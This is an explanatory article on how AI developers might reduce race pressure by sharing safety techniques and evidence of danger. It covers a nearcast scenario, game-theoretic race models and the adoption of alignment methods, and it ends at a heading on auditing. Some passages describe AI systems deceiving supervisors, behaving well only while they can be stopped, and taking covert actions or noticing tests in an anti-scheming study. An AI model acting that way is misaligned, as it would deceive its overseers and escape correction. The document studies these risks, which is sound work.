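# Reducing race pressure by sharing safety techniques and evidence of danger with rival AI developers

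## Why would a leading AI developer help its rivals with safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, money and researchers, yet some of them also publish safety research, let competitors test their models, and ask governments for rules that would bind the whole industry. Companies do not normally help their competitors make better products. The usual explanation for why some AI developers do is that the damage from a sufficiently powerful AI system might extend beyond its developer's customers. A developer that believes this has a stake in how careful its rivals are, whether or not it is ahead of them.

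The difficulty is race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a competitor might get ahead. In July 2026 people at all four companies signed a petition about it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. The pressure would matter less if developers already knew how to make very capable systems safe. But one insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) thought that Anthropic was trying its best and still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far beyond human ability to behave as its developers intend.

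### Magma and IAIA

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked through the problem using an imaginary company. He called the exercise a nearcast, a strategic analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. By transformative AI he meant systems that could automate nearly everything people do to advance science and technology. On his site, Cold Takes, he defended the method by arguing that the situation closest to today is the easiest to picture. One can then ask how that picture would be wrong if events took another course.

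The company, "Magma", has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year. Its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present systems, is between six months and two years. That is only the time before someone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The whole episode could last much longer, since Magma will try to stay ahead.

Magma trains its systems by having supervisors reward good behaviour across a wide range of tasks, but supervisors can reward only what looks good to them. A system might learn to exploit their mistakes, or to behave well only while people can stop it. Karnofsky compared this to King Lear, who discovered how his daughters would treat him only after he had handed over his power. Good behaviour in ordinary tests therefore does not prove that a system is safe.

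The other invented party is "IAIA", an international AI agency whose name is modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. IAIA tracks the projects that might produce transformative AI, presses careless ones to improve, passes on safety information, and in the extreme case tries to have a project shut down. For most of the scenario it relies mainly on informal legitimacy, since governments tend to follow its recommendations because they respect its expertise. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both mean well and trust each other, which he admitted was rosy. In 2022, he also thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator, but not too early to work out how one might monitor AI projects.

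In the nearcast, until Magma has a system that is both transformative and aligned, its priorities are alignment work, security against theft, deals with other companies, and what Karnofsky called public goods. Public goods help every developer see and reduce the danger. Examples include demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors and findings about which alignment methods work. Once Magma has such a system, it keeps producing public goods with the system's help.

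### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma faces danger whether or not it deploys its own system. If it does, the system may pursue goals that nobody intended, which is called action risk. Inaction risk is the danger from holding back while others deploy theirs. If Magma's leaders decide never to build such a system, they remove the action risk but leave development to companies that may well be less careful.

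*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers' situation to a race in which each runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all the runners. The argument for helping rivals rests mainly on this shared danger. A rival's mistake would help the leader in an ordinary race, but here it could destroy the leader too.

A large lead helps because it gives a developer time for testing, but it doesn't make rivals' systems safer. Suppose that Magma is a year ahead and spends the whole year on safety. Even if that work succeeds completely, a rival will have a comparable system at the end of the year, and it will be no safer than it would have been otherwise. Magma could then use its aligned system for defence, for instance to find and patch security holes before hostile systems exploit them, or to spot dangerous behaviour by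 other AI systems. Karnofsky hoped that this would work but gave several reasons why it might not. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if the defenders had far greater resources. Methods that align one generation of systems may fail on the next. Less careful developers may spend more and pull ahead. And a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, would eliminate the lead immediately.

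Later writing assumes Magma has less of a lead. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a company of the same name that is within a few months of the frontier as of early 2025. A developer in that position can hardly plan on being a year ahead of its rivals.

Luck also affects the outcome, so the company that spends most on alignment may not end up with the safest system. Two writers extending the nearcast made this point by imagining one firm with a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and another with a 4% chance. When the stronger firm tests its finished system, good tests will more often than not push its estimate of success below 4%, because the system was probably going to be misaligned. It should then prefer to let the other firm try. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why even a developer confident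 in its own safety team might want a competent rival, and want that rival to have the best methods available.

The standard argument against slowing down AI is that other countries would pull ahead. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, relays a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded people would mostly slow AI in the United States while developers elsewhere went fast and took the lead. AI Impacts thought that people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss slowing down. Alexander himself has doubts about the picture of a race. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that nobody "won" electricity, the car or the computer in a way that overturned the balance of power. Some inventors got rich, and every developed country now has these technologies. With AI, he would rather see everyone adopt a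 working alignment solution than see the "good guys" merely get there first, and any developer that agrees has a reason to share its safety techniques.

### What causes race pressure?

Karnofsky mostly treated race pressure as a single force. A reader commenting on the nearcast objected that race pressure has several components, and urged people to think carefully about what causes racing before trying to counteract it. This seems right, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. It therefore helps to separate four causes.

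**Profit** gives a company a reason to hurry even if it trusts its rivals completely, because the first to offer a new capability can expect customers, investors and recruits. Shareholders might also sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable product to avoid putting the world at risk. The market rewards some safety work, since customers dislike products that misbehave, but Karnofsky worried that a product could be safe enough to sell and still be far from safe.

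**Distrust of what the rival would do with power.** A developer may believe that very capable AI will confer great power and that a competitor would misuse it. The commenter doubted that this was a real reason to race, arguing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't know what they would do with so much power, let alone whether they would use it better than each other. If they thought harder about it, they might find that they would do much the same things. The commenter suspected that other motives for racing were psychological and that fairly small incentives could outweigh them. The commenter probably dismissed the distrust too quickly, because even an unfounded fear can make a company hurry, and between rival states the fear may be well founded.

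A developer that thinks its systems are harmless sees no reason to slow down. The commenter conceded this outright. That belief is also hard to correct by waiting for accidents, because a misaligned system might behave well until it no longer had to.

A company that cannot see how close its rivals are has to allow for the possibility that they are very close, and its own secrecy puts them in the same position. In 2022, Karnofsky had the impression that companies had radically different estimates of who would matter most in the end. The competitor a developer fears may even be a group it has not yet heard of.

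### The alignment tax

All four causes are stronger when the alignment tax is high. This tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely rather than carelessly. Suppose a project would take twenty months if done carelessly and twenty-two if done safely, a tax of 10%. Magma has a lead of at least six months, so it can build safely and still finish first. But if two companies are one month apart and only the leader builds safely, it loses its lead. If only the follower builds safely, it falls three months behind instead of one.

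Karnofsky used the same 10% figure to describe a world in which alignment turns out to be relatively easy, and he still found that world nerve-wracking. With many developers in the field, just one that declines to put in the extra 10% may be enough to cause a disaster. The size of the alignment tax therefore matters most at the companies least willing or able to bear it, which are probably not the ones doing the best safety research.

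### How sharing could help

A leader can try to change this by three routes.

Sharing safety techniques can make caution easier for rivals by reducing the work it takes. When Magma publishes a method that works, a rival only has to apply it, not discover it. Karnofsky imagined IAIA going further and turning the best known methods into a minimum standard, so that any system above a given level of capability would have to do as well in alignment tests as if its developer had used them. Formal race models examine whether a racing company then becomes safer overall or offsets part of the gain by moving faster.

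Sharing evidence of danger can change the beliefs of rivals that doubt AI systems can cause serious harm. This evidence can be test results, demonstrations or incident reports. Honest testing may also show that the danger is low. Karnofsky welcomed this possibility too, because careful developers who learned this could move ahead with more confidence and would be more likely to keep their lead.

Sharing safety techniques and evidence of danger can also assure each developer that the others will be careful. Karnofsky described two companies that would both love to go slowly but race because each fears the other. If so, reliable knowledge of the other's caution is enough to let both slow down. Axios, however, called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. A strict prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve, because each side gains by racing even when it is certain that the other will hold back.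 Assurance alone then changes nothing, and somebody has to make racing a worse choice than holding back. Which description fits better depends a good deal on how much of the pressure comes from profit. A written promise may help in the case Karnofsky described. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, though it is less clear who would decide whether a rival met that description.

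Four measures are open to a developer that wants to use these routes.

| Measure | Main route | How it could lower race pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing alignment methods | Cheaper safety | A rival loses less time and money by being careful |
| Sharing test results and demonstrations of danger | Changed beliefs, with some assurance | Doubters can examine the evidence, and rivals learn what the developer checks in its own models |
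| Backing common standards and laws | Assurance | Developers pay a similar alignment tax, and outside enforcement makes their promises easier to believe |
| Briefing governments | Changed beliefs, then assurance | Officials who accept the evidence can bind developers who do not |

The nearcast also includes deals that go beyond sharing information, such as mergers or companies owning shares in one another. These would affect the profit motive more directly, though competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

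The four measures do little to reduce distrust of a rival's intentions. An aligned system does what its developer wants, so a company or government that fears a rival's goals may see sharing an alignment method as helping the wrong side. Briefings can also backfire, as Karnofsky noted, because officials who hear that a technology is dangerously powerful may conclude that their country should deploy it before anyone else does. Partly for such reasons, he recommended selective sharing, which means giving different information to the public, cautious rivals and governments.

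The main objection to this approach is capability spillover, which occurs when information that a developer shares for safety improves its rivals' AI capabilities. If the information speeds up careless developers more than it makes them careful, the leader will have given up part of its lead and made the race more dangerous.

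## Does cheaper safety or clearer danger make a racing rival more careful?

A rival that receives a better safety technique can keep its current speed and face less danger, or go faster and accept the same danger as before. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models to work out which it would choose. None of the models closely resembles a real AI company, but each makes its assumptions explicit, so readers can see which ones a conclusion depends on.

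How sharing affects a rival's caution depends largely on what the shared work changes. Some techniques make precautions easier to take, while others make it less dangerous to skip them, and these can have opposite effects.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

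A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e),

where Δ is the gap in capability between the winner and the runner-up. Suppose that the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The winner's safety is then 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

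The formula comes from the runner-up's incentive to overtake the leader. If the leader chooses safety of 0.8, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.4. It has no reason to do this, because it also gets 0.4, half of the leader's 0.8, by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the runner-up could win with safety of just under 0.5, and it would prefer that to the 0.45 it gets by losing. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above 0.8 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

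More enmity makes that temptation stronger. At e = 1, the same leader's safety level drops to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. A smaller gap also lowers safety. If the leader published something that raised the runner-up's capability by 0.1 and had no other effect, the gap would shrink to 0.3. With enmity back at 0.5, the leader's safety level would then fall from 0.8 to 0.6. In this model, capability spillover does damage because the leader has to hurry when its rival is closer.

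A lower alignment tax has the opposite effect. Suppose a shared method makes precautions slow every team half as much, so that the score becomes c − s/2. The same gap then supports twice as much safety. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, because dropping a precaution now gains a team less speed. The winner gives up exactly as much speed as before, so the whole benefit goes into safety. Even if the method also gave rivals some capability, sharing it would still help as long as the spillover closed less than half of the gap.

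Armstrong and colleagues expressed the same idea through µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. In every version of their model, a higher µ means less risk. They doubted that anyone could change µ much, because it depends largely on the technology, and suggested steering research towards approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage. Publishing a method that makes precautions easy for everyone would be one way to do this.

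One can also try to lower enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reuses the formula for the winner's safety and adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and the firms regard the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. This has the same effect as lowering enmity by about 44%, and would raise a winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The pledge works because it reduces how much firms can gain by beating one another, which sharing techniques or evidence of danger does not do.

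### Knowing how strong a rival is

The best-known result of *Racing to the Precipice* comes from comparing teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | Lower enmity, risk-taking matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
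|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When enmity is high, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose complete safety, because they would lose at least as much as they gained from a small cut in safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker, so most races have a fairly careful winner. If capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks when they are close to each other, which is common. With less enmity and a low µ, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

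This result is a reason for caution about revealing capabilities, but not a reason to withhold evidence of danger, because every team in the model already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. In practice, it is hard to share evidence of danger without revealing capabilities. For example, a test showing that an AI system can break into computer networks also shows rivals how strong the system is.

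The warning also depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to watch its rivals and respond. A team can therefore use what it knows about a rival only to judge how careful it can be without falling behind.

### The offset

The case where the winner puts its whole saving into safety is favourable to sharing. Real developers might use part of the saving to go faster, and a simple multiplication shows how much they can use this way before sharing does harm.

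The risk from a rival's project can be written as k × v, where v is its speed and k is the hazard that each unit of speed adds. If v is 1 and k is 10%, the risk is 10%. Suppose a shared technique cuts k to 5%. If the rival keeps its old speed, the risk falls to 5%. If it speeds up by half, the risk is 7.5%, so the extra speed cancels half of the safety gain. At twice the old speed, the risk is back to 10%. At 2.5 times the old speed, the risk is 12.5%, and everyone would have been safer if the leader had kept the technique to itself.

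More generally, let k′ and v′ be the hazard and speed after sharing. Risk falls only if k′v′ is less than kv, which is the same as

v′/v < k/k′.

Sharing helps, in other words, only if speed rises by a smaller factor than hazard falls.

How much a rival speeds up depends on how much it benefits from going faster. Suppose that each doubling of speed brings the same benefit, and that risk, and with it expected loss, grows in proportion to speed. If a safety technique halves the risk at any given speed, the rival's best choice is to double its speed, which returns the risk to its original level. If the benefits of speed tail off faster than this, the rival offsets only part of the safety gain. If they tail off more slowly, as they might when a small advantage wins a huge market, it speeds up enough to increase the risk. A rival already going as fast as it can gets the full reduction in risk.

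The product is a simplification, because a faster project is exposed to some dangers for fewer months, and other dangers, such as theft of a finished model, may hardly depend on speed.

### When a safer technology tempts states to use it

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines the offset in a race between two states. Both states learn about a technology over time, at a speed that depends partly on luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

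In one worked example enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version always has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. What happens depends on the danger of the powerful version:

- If its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can stay out, and the two use the most powerful version only if they draw level.
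- Above about 20%, neither need deploy anything while one is ahead, and once level they can settle for the weaker version.

Suppose research lowers the danger of the powerful version from just above 17% to just below it. Each use is slightly safer, but the states use it far more readily, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Safety research reduces the overall risk again only when the technology becomes so safe that both states would have deployed the powerful version anyway.

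Greater enmity between rivals never lowers the risk of disaster, but it makes safety research more reliable at reducing that risk. Bitter rivals already deploy dangerous versions of their systems, so a safety improvement can't make them much less cautious. Friendlier rivals have been holding back, and an improvement may persuade them to deploy. A developer could therefore do more good by sharing a technique with a reckless competitor than with one that is waiting for such a technique before it deploys.

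The reversal depends on an improvement that makes the powerful version safer but leaves the weaker one unchanged. A technique that made both safer would not necessarily lead a state to switch versions. The states also choose among only a few versions, so a tiny change in danger can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. The draft covers safety improvements available to both sides but does not model the decision to share them.

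The model of Stafford and colleagues also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on close races. In the older model, a smaller gap always makes the winner less careful. In theirs, a capable state that is behind and hates losing may cut corners on safety to have any chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. Some capability spillover to such a rival could therefore reduce risk, but it would be harmful if the rival had been about to give up.

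### Sharing as part of a bargain

A leader that publishes a technique gets nothing in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (also a preliminary draft), Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a lagging state if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

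Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader promises regular payments, both sides know that the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard capable enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The bargain can survive even when neither side can perfectly observe whether the other is keeping to it.

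However, this works only at some distances between the leader and the laggard. If everyday AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and finishing first matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader into a deal.

In this model, the leader lets its rival gain capability, which it would normally fear, in exchange for the rival's restraint. But the leader cannot trade a method it has already published, since the rival has it whether or not it holds back. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so it supports trading technical knowledge in general but has little bearing on alignment methods in particular.

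### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

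Profits grow with a firm's own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, they always develop at full speed. If both pace, they climb to the threshold and then rise with it. Whether either pattern can last depends on the hazard above the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can race forever but cannot pace forever.
- Above (1 − g)α, they can pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable.
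- In between, either pattern can last.

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in their examples. If g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 1.2 is high enough to sustain pacing and rule out permanent racing, so the firms could stay on the threshold in complete safety. If a shared technique cut the hazard to 0.4, only racing would last, and the firms would be in permanent danger.

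Now suppose the shared work speeds up safety research and raises g from 0.5 to 0.9. The cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and even a hazard of 0.4 is enough for pacing. A firm that keeps to the threshold now gives up very little growth, so it has less to gain by running ahead. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still last when the hazard is low enough, however fast safety research moves.

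In the model, a piece of alignment research could have either effect. It favours pacing if it raises the threshold faster by letting developers build more capable systems without danger, and racing if it only makes overshooting the threshold less deadly. This is a reason to prefer sharing methods for determining when a system is safe, or for making it safe, over methods that only limit the damage from an unsafe one.

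Evidence of danger is easier to fit into the model. Suppose g is 0.5 and both firms believe the hazard is 0.4 when it is really 1.2. If they learn the truth, each has a reason to stop racing. This is an inference from the model's cutoffs, since its firms know the hazard from the start, and it requires both firms to be convinced. Learning the truth would have the opposite effect on a firm that had overestimated the danger.

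In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, its payoff is 0.3396 in the paper's units, against 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down is the better choice only if the rival will pace too once it has caught up. This situation is close to Karnofsky's picture of two companies that race because they fear each other, and assurance can help most here.

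Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can see a rival's systems only after deployment. If this delays detection by six months and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly goes at full speed will have gained three months' worth of full-speed development on its rival by the time the rival finds out. At hazards where pacing depends on the threat of a renewed race, too long a delay makes cheating worthwhile. The delay doesn't matter at low hazards, where the firms could not have paced anyway, or above the upper cutoff, where they can pace however long it is.

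So transparency about capabilities helps here, while in *Racing to the Precipice* it usually does harm, because the two models differ in timing. A firm that can respond to what it sees can threaten to race if its rival does, and this threat deters both from racing. Teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot make such a threat. AI companies do respond to each other, so the newer model seems the better guide for developers that watch each other over several years. A final sprint, in which no one has time to react, would be closer to the older model.

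Neither firm can influence the safety threshold, which rises by itself. The model therefore shows how better safety research would affect a race, but not why a firm would pay for that research or give it away.

### How large might the offset be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three AI labs. The race runs from the first system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the baseline, the labs spend half, the race lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the labs all followed the same rule, the one that is best for them jointly, the race would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements, not measurements, from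 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan then asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which only compensates the labs for waiting. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points are again for waiting, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

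The contest's apparent dominance in those figures depends on its strength, which Gan chose so that the labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on capabilities. He also removed one force at a time. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all of the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. The contest is a large part of race pressure in either case, and neither alignment methods nor evidence of danger would remove it.

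The most useful numbers for shared safety work are from the case where safety research becomes more productive. The table's middle column gives the chance of catastrophe if labs kept their old spending on capabilities, and the next column gives the chance after they adjust that spending.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old spending | Risk after labs adjust | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
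| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The labs give back between a quarter and a third of the gain, which easily meets the condition for sharing to help. They also partly offset the benefit of putting more computing power into safety, and Gan applies this result to the audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. When the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs increase the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 54%.

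When safety research is less productive, the labs see less reason to wait because delay is less useful. If the research yields only three quarters as much as in the baseline, they spend 95% of their computing power on capabilities and the chance of catastrophe reaches 89%. Evidence of danger could backfire for the same reason. Proof that no known method works might persuade a lab that waiting is pointless, while a demonstration that safety research can fix a serious problem gives it a reason to slow down.

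Gan's formulas also allow a rough estimate of how labs would respond to clearer danger if delay still helped. If every lab came to believe the hazard was twice as high at each stage, and nothing else changed, each month of delay would be worth twice as much. Judging from his results for a contest half as strong, the labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the period would stretch to about 30 months. That is a large response, but doubling the hazard would raise the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to about 94%, and the labs in the baseline already race despite the 75% chance.

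One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

One of Gan's results runs against the usual fear of capability spillover. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead by working faster. This requires every lab to publish everything immediately. A delay would give the publisher a head start, and a lab that published alone would fall behind. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. The result is better read as a measure of how much the contest matters than as advice to a leading developer.

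The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% or the period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed race. In the model, the labs also commit to one level of spending for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival or reward it for holding back.

### How people behave in an artificial race

Models assume that racers work out their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

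Unsafe choices added to the participant's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. Someone who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. People in the 10% group seemed somewhat readier to take risks, but from the second round on the difference was not statistically clear.

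A rival's last move mattered much more. After seeing the other person choose unsafe development, a participant had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of doing the same. Someone who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. This was the most consistent pattern in the data, but the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new test.

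The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen safe development, each step ahead lowered a participant's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also disappeared when the participant who was ahead had just made an unsafe choice.

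In this experiment, a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that gives a leading AI developer a reason to help its rivals. Participants also knew the odds from the start. Telling someone that a known risk is 90% rather than 60% is quite different from convincing a sceptical company that there is a serious risk at all. Participants' response to a rival's last move is probably more relevant to AI developers, because it suggests that developers may need to see each other being careful as well as hear that the technology is dangerous.

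## Do rivals adopt the alignment methods that a leader publishes?

Models of AI races usually assume that every developer benefits from a safety technique once it is public. In practice, a company benefits only if it notices the technique, decides it is worth the effort, rebuilds it for its own systems and keeps using it. Few companies announce that they have adopted a rival's technique, so the best evidence comes from their technical papers and system cards (reports on a new model and its safety tests). Similar training at two companies is weak evidence of adoption, since each may have come up with it independently.

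Rivals have openly described using two of Anthropic's publications, a training method called Constitutional AI and an auditing tool called Petri. There is much less evidence that rivals have used OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers came out only in August 2026. Much of the difference is probably due to the resources each one takes to use.

### Three parts of the alignment tax

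Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- **Lost performance:** whatever the model does worse because its developer aligned it.
- **Development cost:** researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback.
- **Delay:** the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

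Leike suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, it needs twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. But he warned that this was only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

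Publishing an alignment method reduces rivals' development costs and delays more than it reduces any performance lost by using the method, especially if the leader also releases code and data. OpenAI's first attempt at aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. With data and code from earlier work, it could later produce a fairly good model within three months. But if a method makes models perform worse, a rival that adopts it will also get a worse model, however much help the leader provides.

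Some alignment methods improve the product. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human ratings to produce InstructGPT, scores on a few standard tests fell, but people preferred even a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether alignment work can improve products more generally. If it can, rivals have a commercial reason to copy it even if they don't worry about safety.

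### Training a model on written principles

Before Constitutional AI, developers mostly paid people to compare a model's answers and pick the less harmful one. Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), handed most of this work to the model:

1. The researchers give harmful requests to a model that they have trained only to be helpful.
2. The model criticises its own answer using a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and rewrites it.
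3. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system chooses the one that fits a principle better.
5. These choices train a scoring system, which then supplies the reward for a further round of training.

People who compared the results judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harm ratings, with little or no loss of helpfulness. The new models were also less evasive, since they tended to explain their objections when they refused a request. The method still used human ratings for helpfulness, but it lowered development costs by removing the need to collect new harm ratings whenever the rules changed.

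At least two of Anthropic's rivals have described drawing on its Constitutional AI method. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes safety training loosely inspired by the method, with Google's own content policies as the constitution. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using the method for questions whose answers a program cannot easily check. The model's own votes on answers served as feedback, and DeepSeek reported a large improvement in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek said it liked the method because it made answers better, although Anthropic had developed it mainly to make models harmless.

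OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024) also starts from written rules but uses them differently. The researchers showed a model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, and had it reason through the rules before answering. Another model, which could also see the rules, graded the results. The researchers then trained the model on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn to recall them. A final round of training rewarded answers that followed the specification.

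OpenAI found that its o1 models, trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) better than GPT-4o did. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which customers would notice. The method needs no human-written examples of good answers, but it does need detailed rules and a model that reasons before it answers. A company that already sells such a model would pay little extra per use to adopt the method.

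In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used the method against a danger that customers would rarely see. They taught two models rules against secretly withholding or distorting information (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Across 26 tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

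No rival frontier developer seems to have discussed deliberative alignment as plainly as DeepSeek discussed Constitutional AI. Academic groups have built on the method. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu, Wang and colleagues trained open models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. Average safety scores rose by 40%, while reasoning scores fell by about 1.1%. This suggests that a rival could use something similar with little data and little loss of reasoning performance, but it isn't evidence that any rival has done so.

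### Auditing a rival's model with Petri

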